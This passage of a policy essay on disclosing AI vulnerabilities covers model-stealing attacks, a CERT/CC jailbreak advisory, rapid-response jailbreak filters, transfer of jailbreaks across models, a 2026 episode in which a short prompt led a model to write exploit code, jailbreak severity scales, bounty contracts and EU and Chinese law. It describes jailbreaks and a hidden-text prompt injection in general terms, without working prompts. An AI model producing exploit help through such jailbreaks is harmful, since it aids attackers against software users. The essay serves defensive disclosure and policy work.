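5. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, for example. The weakness there is that people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that.
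6. Publication is therefore more likely to do net harm to security in AI than in software.

Shevlane and Dafoe called this conclusion tentative. They also left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so a researcher could accept their whole argument and still decide to publish.

Several researchers had already defended openness. Rowan Zellers, whose team built a fake news generator called Grover, argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study a real generator. Richard Socher of Salesforce thought researchers needed access to such tools to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI's delay lasted several months.

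Shevlane and Dafoe replied that less capable attackers matter too, and that many of them lack the talent or computing power to repeat the work. They also thought the defenders were often large technology companies, which were the most likely to make the discovery themselves and so had less to learn from a publication. They suggested that researchers who think someone else will publish anyway should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

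Their argument is about people misusing AI, and extending it to weaknesses in AI models gives mixed results. A company can deploy a fix to a hosted chatbot more easily than to installed software, but the fix is less likely to be complete. Their point about well-informed defenders also seems weaker here, since outsiders keep finding jailbreaks that surprise AI companies.

### A weakness that companies could fix outside the model

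Disclosure went well in one AI case in 2024, largely because the developers could change the interface to the model without changing the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could recover the final layer of a commercial model by sending it many queries. This layer is a grid of numbers that turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next word. For under $20, the researchers recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models. This also revealed the models' width, a clue to their overall size that OpenAI had not made public.

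The researchers got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models. They told every service they knew was vulnerable, and shared the attack with several others in case a variant worked on them. After OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces, the researchers published the full method, its costs and a list of possible defences.

What they withheld was mostly what the attack could obtain:

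- They measured the width of two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, and OpenAI confirmed that they had it right, but they left the numbers out at its request.
- They did not carry out the full extraction on those two models, in order to protect the weights.
- They deleted all the data from the attack.

They did publish the widths of three other models, on the grounds that those models had been retired. The six-level scale doesn't capture this kind of withholding, because it measures what a reader learns about the attack, not what the attack yields. A finder could also disclose one without the other for a jailbreak, by printing the prompt and blacking out the model's answer, or the reverse.

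Even here, the fix wasn't complete. Carlini and colleagues say the changes prevent the attack or make it more expensive, but they had already developed slower versions that needed less information from the interface. Publishing still seems right, because they saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and another team had independently found the same weakness, so secrecy would have depended on that team too. A partial fix can be enough when the attack does little harm and each attempt costs money.

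### A warning about jailbreaks on eight services

The outcome was much less clear when CERT/CC published an advisory about two jailbreaks in April 2025. The advisory, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), reports that one worked on eight AI services and the other on seven of them, with almost the same wording each time. It describes the general approach behind each jailbreak in a few sentences but includes no prompt, so it is a description (level 2) with part of the mechanism (level 3).

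The advisory does not make clear whether a remedy existed. It says that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but its list of seven companies includes a statement from only one.

| Company | Date CERT/CC notified it | Statement in the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | Calls it a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw; will keep improving its protections |
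| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | 6 March | None received |
| Meta | 18 March | None received |
| X | 8 April | None received |

DeepSeek's statement doesn't announce a specific fix. The advisory marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, but its main text lists DeepSeek as a service where both jailbreaks worked. The main text also lists Microsoft's Copilot, but Microsoft is missing from the list of companies. X had only 17 days' notice before publication, while the companies CERT/CC told first had 50.

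Some companies may well have blocked the prompts and told CERT/CC informally. But a reader can't find out which ones did, when, or whether anyone tried a reworded prompt afterwards. The advisory also gives users no advice. Its machine-readable version gives a status for only one company, DeepSeek, which it lists as not affected, so a security team that relied on software to read advisories could easily conclude there was nothing to worry about. CERT/CC assigned no CVE number and left the severity scores blank.

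Withholding the prompts was sensible given this uncertainty. The advisory would have been much more useful if it had also given the date and result of a retest of each service. Reporting the retests would have revealed little more about the attack, and other researchers would have known whether publishing more detail was still dangerous.

### Can developers fix jailbreaks quickly?

Google has long doubted that it can fix jailbreaks the way it fixes other bugs. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says there may be an infinite number of jailbreaks for any model. It also says that when Google's staff can't reproduce a report, they often can't tell whether the report is wrong.

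Google again excluded jailbreaks when it launched a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it asked people to report them through its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's reason, that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, saying that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

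The research behind their reply is most likely that of Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, who describe their aim in very similar words. They assumed that no model will ever resist every attack, and measured how well a company could respond after seeing one succeed. In their best method:

1. The company collects at least one successful example of a type of jailbreak.
2. A language model writes about 1,000 imitations of it, each aimed at a different harmful request where possible.
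3. The company trains a filter on the imitations and on harmless conversations.
4. The filter checks each new prompt before the main model answers it.

They tested this on six known types of jailbreak and three models. With one example of each type, the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

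The second figure matters more for disclosure because attackers will change a prompt that stops working. Suppose a jailbreak succeeded on 60% of attempts before the response. A fifteenfold cut would reduce that to 4%, but an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would still have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the company might ban the attacker long before the fiftieth, but the jailbreak would still sometimes work.

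The choice of fix also makes a big difference. A simpler filter that searches for patterns in the text did very well against the original types of jailbreak, but much worse against the modified ones. A developer that installs that kind of filter and retests only the finder's prompt will probably believe it has solved the problem.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the company to notice successful jailbreaks, at least after the fact. It suits attacks that take many exchanges to do serious harm, and they say relying on it alone may be inadequate where a single answer could be disastrous. They also warn that attackers who know how a company responds may design attacks to get around that response. They wrote the modified versions themselves and tested models from 2024, so a determined attacker today could do better or worse.

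Later work also suggests that blocking a class of attacks works unevenly. A training-based defence in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) kept the success rate of attacks in its main tests below 5%, but it helped less against some new combinations of techniques. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. The paper illustrates how a developer could argue that its safeguards are good enough, so it doesn't show that any company patches that fast.

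Google and its critics are partly talking about different problems. Google is right that nobody has shown how to stop all jailbreaks of a model, and the experiments give no reason to expect that soon. But a company can do a lot about a particular type of jailbreak without solving the general problem, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue. That is a good reason for Google to accept reports, and it suggests that a developer rarely needs 90 days for a first response. Barton-Cooper's retests fit this view, since several developers' newer models blocked his prompt, but the retests don't show how long the work took or whether variants still get through.

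Peng and colleagues needed only one real example to generate the rest, so a finder who sends the developer a single working prompt has supplied most of what the developer needs to build a defense. Firms that sell filters may be worse off. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates its filter using a description of each new technique and at least 30 examples, drawn partly from recent papers and online forums. If finders stop publishing examples, firms like Sangfor will need another way to get them.

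### The same attack on other companies' models

A software flaw is usually resolved once the company responsible patches it. But a jailbreak may still work on a dozen other companies' models after the first company fixes it, and publishing at that point would give attackers a method they could still use.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) measured how well jailbreaks transfer between 20 downloadable models, across 380 pairs. Jailbreaks transferred more reliably when two models represented text internally in similar ways, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also shared strong jailbreaks, so a developer can't assume that building its model differently makes it safe. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that jailbreaks made on open models also work on closed ones,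 as the 2023 attack strings did.

It seems better to set one date for publishing a description and a separate condition for publishing the working attack than to wait for every developer to act. Waiting would let the slowest company keep a finding private forever by doing nothing, and its customers are the people who most need the warning.

The finder also has to be free to tell the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks don't clearly permit this. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks explicitly does.

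### Models that nobody can recall

Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who, in 2003, published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace each building's locks with ones that had no master key. Downloaded model weights pose a similar problem, because a developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

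The rapid fixes don't help much against someone who runs his own copy of the model. The filter that Peng and colleagues trained sits in front of the model, so he can leave it out. People usually run old software out of neglect and would be safer if they updated, but someone who wants harmful answers has a reason to keep the old model.

Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model isn't always dangerous. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so a jailbreak prompt may only save them some trouble. Prompt injection harms the firm running the model, so the firm will want any fix. If the developer no longer supports the model, the firm needs to know the mechanism (level 3) to build its own fix.

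### What this means for the level of detail

A developer's announcement that it has blocked a prompt isn't a good reason to publish the prompt if the fix may miss variants. Attackers could use the prompt as a template, and an explanation of why it worked might help them even more. The finder can publish a description (level 2) and her measurements, and withhold the mechanism and the prompt until someone other than the developer has tried fresh variants. If skilled testers found that nearly all the variants failed, and got the same result a few months later, there would be much less reason to withhold anything. Repeating the experiment by Peng and colleagues on current models, with attackers who adapt to each new filter, would show how often to expect that result.

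If an attack also works on other companies' models, the finder should test it on the main competing models shortly before she publishes, and base the level of detail on the most vulnerable one. A prompt that works on only one company's model needs only that company's fix. If it still works on several capable models, she can publish a description on a fixed date and withhold the remaining details, even if the first developer fixed the problem months ago. Public retest results for each service would let other people check when those models are no longer vulnerable.

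Once people have downloaded a model's weights, waiting for a patch may achieve nothing, so the decision depends on how much the model can help an attacker. If the model is too weak to give dangerous help, the finder might as well publish the jailbreak in full, since readers benefit and a delay protects nobody. If it could give real help with a weapon, she should be prepared never to publish the prompt. The most useful evidence would compare how much harmful help people get with the jailbreak with how much they get by retraining the model or using public jailbreaks. If the new prompt made little difference, keeping it secret would protect very few people.

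## Who decides, and by what measure of severity

A finder needs to know how much a model could help an attacker before she can set the level of detail to match. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this in the case of a jailbreak that Amazon had reported. Claude Fable 5 stopped being publicly available three days after its release.

### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, with filters meant to stop it from giving dangerous help with cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

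Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code demonstrating how to exploit it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share its findings. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It isn't clear when Amazon first told Anthropic, and Amazon told Axios that it doesn't share details of such discussions.

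An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

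The public learned about the technique in stages, mostly from Anthropic's side. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence", but it also described the technique in a sentence. Anthropic then asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She wrote a detailed blog post, and by 15 June Fortune (2026) was reporting the wording of the three-word prompt. Within three days, public knowledge had gone from a notice (level 1) to something close to a working attack (level 5).

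Moussouris gave the details to show that the finding was minor. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that normal defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Moussouris and others also signed an open letter asking the Secretary of Commerce to lift the controls. Publishing the wording let other security specialists judge for themselves. It also carried little risk that week, because nobody could use Fable 5.

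The two sides still disagree about what happened that Friday. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused a fix. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" in a Politico interview quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

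They also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Axios's sources said that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and each of the eight other models it names, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

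Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result and chose Moussouris as the reviewer. Its first statement mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that the model had identified, while the exploit code appears in its account of 30 June. But its claim is specific enough for others to test. The administration's public case relied more on the reputation of the finder, whom it called a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS still considered the severity contested two weeks later.

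Access returned after Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

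This outcome doesn't fit either account very well. If the technique only gave access to routine defensive work, the new filter makes the model less useful for little gain. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a "single safety filter tuned to block one technique", which seems a weak remedy if the technique threatened national security.

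The episode also gave the government a larger role. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

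### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic responded by proposing a common way to measure jailbreaks, which it is developing with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It published a draft within days of restoring Fable 5. Mitchell (2026) reported on the draft on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

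- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to an initial level. Whoever rates the jailbreak can then raise that level, for example because no fix is expected from the developer, but cannot lower it.

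Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before the flaw became public in December 2021 would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero on capability gain today.

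If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would also be CJS-0. An official who believed it unlocked abilities found only in Mythos would give it a high score. Using the scale, the two sides could have seen that they disagreed about capability gain and settled the matter by giving the same task to several other models. Instead, on 12 June they argued about the much less useful question of whether a safeguard had failed.

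### Publishing the attack raises its score

The draft scale gives the full discoverability score to a technique that is already public, and zero to one that takes months of specialist work "and/or which is kept confidential by a trusted reporter". A jailbreak's severity rating therefore depends partly on what the finder decides to publish.

In an invented example, a tester takes two days to find a jailbreak called Lantern, which makes a model give expert-level help with several kinds of cyberattack. For simplicity, each axis in this example runs from 0 to 4.

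| Axis | She tells only the developer | She publishes the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 12 |

The total rises by half, although the model gives each user of the prompt the same help as before. If the extra points move Lantern up one level, publication makes its rated severity several times higher.

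This makes sense if the scale is meant to measure how dangerous a jailbreak is today, since more attackers can use a public prompt. A developer needs to know that when deciding what to fix first. But the score is a poor guide to whether the tester should publish. She might see the 8, decide that Lantern is only moderately serious and post the prompt, which would raise the score to 12. Someone who wanted to keep Lantern secret could make the opposite mistake and cite the 12 as proof that it was always too dangerous to discuss.

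The rule could also distort incentives. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds, so a tester whose report has stalled could get a faster response by publishing. A developer can also keep severity ratings low for jailbreaks of its models by having testers sign confidentiality agreements. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intended either effect, and a developer that handled reports well would give testers little reason to publish just to get a faster response.

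A more basic problem is that the wording could allow the same technique to receive either the highest or the lowest score. A technique that is "so easy to find that it might as well be public" scores 4, but one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0. Lantern, which took two days to find, could arguably qualify for both. Anthropic's outline of 30 June had no confidentiality clause. It gave a low score if obtaining the technique required specialist knowledge. That is closer to what a finder needs to know, because her silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding the technique.

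Software security has a better arrangement. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate software flaws, has a base score for the flaw itself and a separate measure of whether exploit code is available. Anthropic could similarly report two scores for each jailbreak, one for the present and one for if the prompt became public. Lantern would score 8 now and 12 if published, and the 4-point difference would be the part of the risk that the tester controls. She could also estimate the score for publishing a description (level 2) or an explanation of the mechanism (level 3), either of which might raise discoverability by only a point or two.

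### The Forum's framework and 0DIN's formula

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose members already exchange information about vulnerabilities, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it "strikingly similar" to the draft from Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

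The Forum also uses four factors, which Kumari lists in *Explained* as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Each is scored from 0 to 3, and together the scores produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rating, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't be rated critical just because it is famous.

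Publishing the attack still raises the score, because ease of discovery is rated 3 if anyone can look the technique up and use it, and 0 if finding it takes a great deal of paid computing, privileged access or specialised equipment. Tom's Hardware mentions only these difficulties when describing the bottom score, which suggests that a promise of secrecy doesn't earn a zero by itself. If so, the Forum has removed the more troublesome half of the circularity.

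The tester found Lantern in two days without special access, so on the Forum's scale it might start at 1 or 2 for ease of discovery and rise to 3 on publication. On Anthropic's scale, it could go from the bottom of the axis to the top. An easy jailbreak's score would hardly change on the Forum's scale, because it would already reflect how easily someone else could find the jailbreak.

0DIN, Mozilla's programme for buying and selling reports of AI flaws, leaves publicity out altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* rates a jailbreak from 0 to 10:

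Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak works on, and BM is the share of tested models. RT is the share of subjects it works for, and FD is the average quality of the harmful answers, from 0 to 1. Suppose Lantern works on models from two of five companies, on six of ten models and for half of the subjects, with an average quality of 0.7. Its score is 10 × (0.10 + 0.09 + 0.15 + 0.21) = 5.5. The score is the same whether or not anyone has published the jailbreak.

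The score can fall as developers fix their models. If one of the two companies blocks Lantern, leaving it working on only two models out of ten, the score drops to 4.4, assuming the quality and range of the answers stay the same. The tester could recalculate the score before each decision about how much detail to publish, and her earlier decisions would not affect the result. Thal (2026) says in *JEF Framework Expansion* that 0DIN uses the score to standardise how it sorts and discloses vulnerabilities.

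0DIN's formula has a different weakness. It doesn't account for what an attacker could get elsewhere, so a detailed answer gets the same score whether the information is closely held or widely published. 0DIN partly corrects for this by rejecting techniques that work only on a few models it considers too permissive, but that is much cruder than comparing a jailbreak with all the tools available. The formula would have been little use in the Fable 5 dispute, which was mainly about what other models could do.

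CNAS proposed a fourth way to judge severity. One of its axes, diffusion, measures how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, and it distinguishes an openly published technique from an openly published prompt. The CNAS method is the only one of the four that clearly treats an explanation (level 3) differently from a working attack (level 5).

| Scale | Compared with help available elsewhere? | Effect of publishing the prompt | Effect of keeping it confidential |
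|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Yes | Full score for discoverability | Zero for discoverability, if the reporter is trusted |
| Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 | Yes | Full score for ease of discovery | Apparently none |
| 0DIN | No | None | None |
| CNAS | Yes | Raises diffusion, by more than publishing the technique does | Keeps diffusion low |

### What the contracts allow

Someone has to choose the numbers on each of these scales. At present, the developer usually does this and also tends to decide what the finder may say.

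OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outside testers for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Testers must apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's terms, which bar a tester from revealing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent", and OpenAI's, which are just as broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

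These terms cover every level of detail. A tester would need permission even to say that she had found a jailbreak and that the company had taken four months to fix it, just as she would to publish the prompt. The terms also cover resolved jailbreaks, so she would still need permission after the fix, when under coordinated disclosure she would usually be free to publish.

The usual reason for secrecy is that attackers could use a jailbreak before the developer blocks it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. Anthropic gives a similar reason in the rules of its ordinary security bounty, which covers flaws in its code and infrastructure. It asks researchers to coordinate the timing of disclosure to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others. The draft severity scale implies a further reason, because Anthropic seems to regard a confidential jailbreak as less dangerous than a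 public one.

It can also be reasonable to keep some prompts private after a fix, since modified versions may still work. For a prompt that produces weapons instructions, that could justify years of secrecy. But it doesn't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the fix took.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the contracts protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Legal scholars have also warned that companies may avoid documenting a risk because the record could later help people who sue them. These motives are plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer them from the companies' incentives. Both also have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper found a jailbreak that he struggled to report and Gleave runs FAR.AI,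 which tests models for developers.

The terms seem to deter some testers. Users of the forum Hacker News objected that OpenAI's recent biology bounty silenced participants and gave them no recourse if the company rejected a report. One who was interested in the subject thought signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. If so, contracts meant to keep prompts private may lead some testers to publish them, though nobody has counted how many refuse to sign.

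Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay, and it covers only one model and one kind of harm. It also doesn't specify how much detail to publish, so a tester who has agreed a date still has to decide whether to publish a description of the jailbreak or the prompt itself.

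Barton-Cooper and Gleave think pressure from the government explains why Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks than about weapons. The programme came a few weeks after the Fable 5 episode, which supports their view. But the difference could also be reasonable. Security teams worldwide can use a report on a cyberattack technique to defend themselves, while very few people can do anything useful with a prompt for making a biological weapon. That would justify stricter rules on prompts, but not rules that stop a tester from warning a government or another company with the same weakness.

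Even a policy that sounds permissive can give the developer a veto. In a version of its ordinary bounty rules dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic "fully" supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities, but asks them not to reveal that a vulnerability exists until they have its written confirmation. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation, so if Anthropic never replies, a researcher who follows them can't publish even a notice (level 1). The programme doesn't cover jailbreaks.

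### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to adopt narrower contracts straight away that would let testers describe their findings in general terms after a fix. Developers would also publish the criteria they use to grade jailbreaks. Ideally, a tester who disputed a grade could appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

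In the longer term, they propose that a separate organisation take over most of the job:

1. It accepts reports all year, after checking who is submitting them.
2. It grades each jailbreak on a common scale, with help from specialists in the relevant field.
3. It tells every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that gives developers a limited period to fix the problem.
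4. When the embargo ends, it helps the finder publish and credits her, and pays her from a fund that the developers provide.
5. It publishes figures for each model on how many jailbreaks people found, how severe they were and how long fixes took.

Their model is CERT/CC, which can already receive AI reports through the FLARE-AI form. The biggest change from current practice would be that no single company could suppress a finding indefinitely.

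The clearinghouse might have helped with Fable 5. If Amazon had sent its report there, Anthropic and the government would have received the same document on the same day. The clearinghouse could have tried the task on other models before anyone had to decide whether to withdraw one. It couldn't have stopped the government from acting sooner, but officials would have had a severity grade from someone other than Anthropic or Amazon.

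A coordinator can't make companies cooperate, though. When CERT/CC warned seven companies about two jailbreaks in 2025, its advisory included a statement from only one of them. The clearinghouse would also depend on developers for money, and a developer that disliked its grades could stop paying. Its large collection of working attacks on many companies' models would be an attractive target for thieves. The clearinghouse could reduce that risk by deleting each prompt once the affected models were out of use, keeping only a hash and the test results.

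CNAS would give the work to the US government. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would take in reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models and rate their severity. Decisions to authorise public disclosure would go through the same process. The government could act on its findings, which a private clearinghouse couldn't. But the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it could have reasons to keep a useful jailbreak secret. Foreign developers might also hesitate to cooperate with it.

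Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of "significant jailbreaks" and to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. It will also take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities created by a presidential order of 2 June 2026. This gives officials more information, but Anthropic still judges which jailbreaks are significant enough to report.

| Arrangement | Who rates the jailbreak | When the finder can publish | Who else learns of it |
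|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties | The developer | When the developer consents | Nobody, unless the developer agrees |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme | Anthropic | After coordinating the timing | Any affected developer the finder tells |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | When a limited embargo ends | All affected developers and the relevant governments |
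| CNAS's process | The US government | When the government authorises it | Agencies across the US government |

### European and Chinese law

Rules in the European Union and China already take some of these decisions away from developers and finders. Both sets of rules mainly cover conventional hardware and software.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, Article 14 requires manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must report it to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in stages, with more detail each time.

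| Deadline | What the manufacturer reports |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning, including the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| 72 hours after learning of it | General information about the product, the flaw and the exploit, and what the manufacturer and users can do about them |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | A description of the flaw with its severity and impact, any information about the attacker, and details of the fix |

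Suppose Deskhand's developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 13 April that a supplier has used hidden text to get a customer's invoices approved. The developer must send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases the fix on 20 April, the final report is due by 4 May. Of the six levels, the first report is roughly a notice and the later ones are descriptions. Article 14 doesn't require the developer to hand over the invoice file.

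The public gets less information than the authorities do. The manufacturer must tell affected users about the exploited flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. A separate part of the Act requires manufacturers to publish information about flaws once they have fixed them, including a description, the affected products, the severity and how users can fix them. Manufacturers can delay this if publishing would do more harm than good, but only until users have had a chance to install the fix. This amounts to a legal minimum of level 2 for fixed flaws, which none of the AI companies' jailbreak programmes offers.

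Article 14 puts these duties on manufacturers, so it doesn't govern what an independent finder may publish. It also doesn't apply to a jailbreak that only researchers have used.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. That seems broad enough to cover prompt injection in a product like Deskhand, where an outsider uses the customer's software against the customer. Jailbreaks fit much less well, because a flaw counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Someone who jailbreaks a model on his own computer is the owner. With a hosted chatbot, the AI company owns the system, so a regulator could argue that the definition applies. But the Act covers products and the remote services they need to work, and a chatbot that people use only through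 a website may fall outside it. The Act's preamble mentions adversarial attacks as a risk that makers of high-risk AI products should assess, but Article 14 doesn't mention model behaviour.

China's rules on security flaws in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. They restrict finders directly. Product makers must report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Anyone who publishes information about a flaw has to follow further rules:

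- They can't publish before the maker offers a remedy, unless they have discussed it with the maker and the authorities have assessed the case.
- They can't publish details of flaws in networks and systems that organisations are currently using.
- They can't publish or supply programs and tools made specifically for exploiting flaws in ways that endanger network security.
- They must publish a remedy or precaution together with the flaw.
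- They can't give unpublished information about a flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

These rules address the level of detail much more directly than Article 14 does. A Chinese researcher who found Deskhand's weakness could publish a description after the fix, but she would take a serious legal risk if she released software that produced malicious invoices, however long she waited. Under the European rules, she could publish either.

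China's ban on telling foreigners about unpublished flaws would also limit an international clearinghouse. Researchers in China could report a flaw to an American developer, but couldn't send the unpublished details to an organisation abroad that wanted to warn everyone else. Outsiders have jailbroken models from both DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and researchers in China who study those models closely could be unable to pass on what they learn to the clearinghouse.

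It is unclear whether the Chinese rules apply to jailbreaks. They cover security flaws in hardware and software, but don't define a flaw or mention AI models. An error in the code around a model is clearly covered, and prompt injection probably is too, since it lets an outsider interfere with someone else's system. A prompt that makes a chatbot give forbidden answers could count as a content problem rather than a security flaw. It also isn't obvious that a paragraph of ordinary text is a "tool", though a cautious researcher in China would probably assume that it is.
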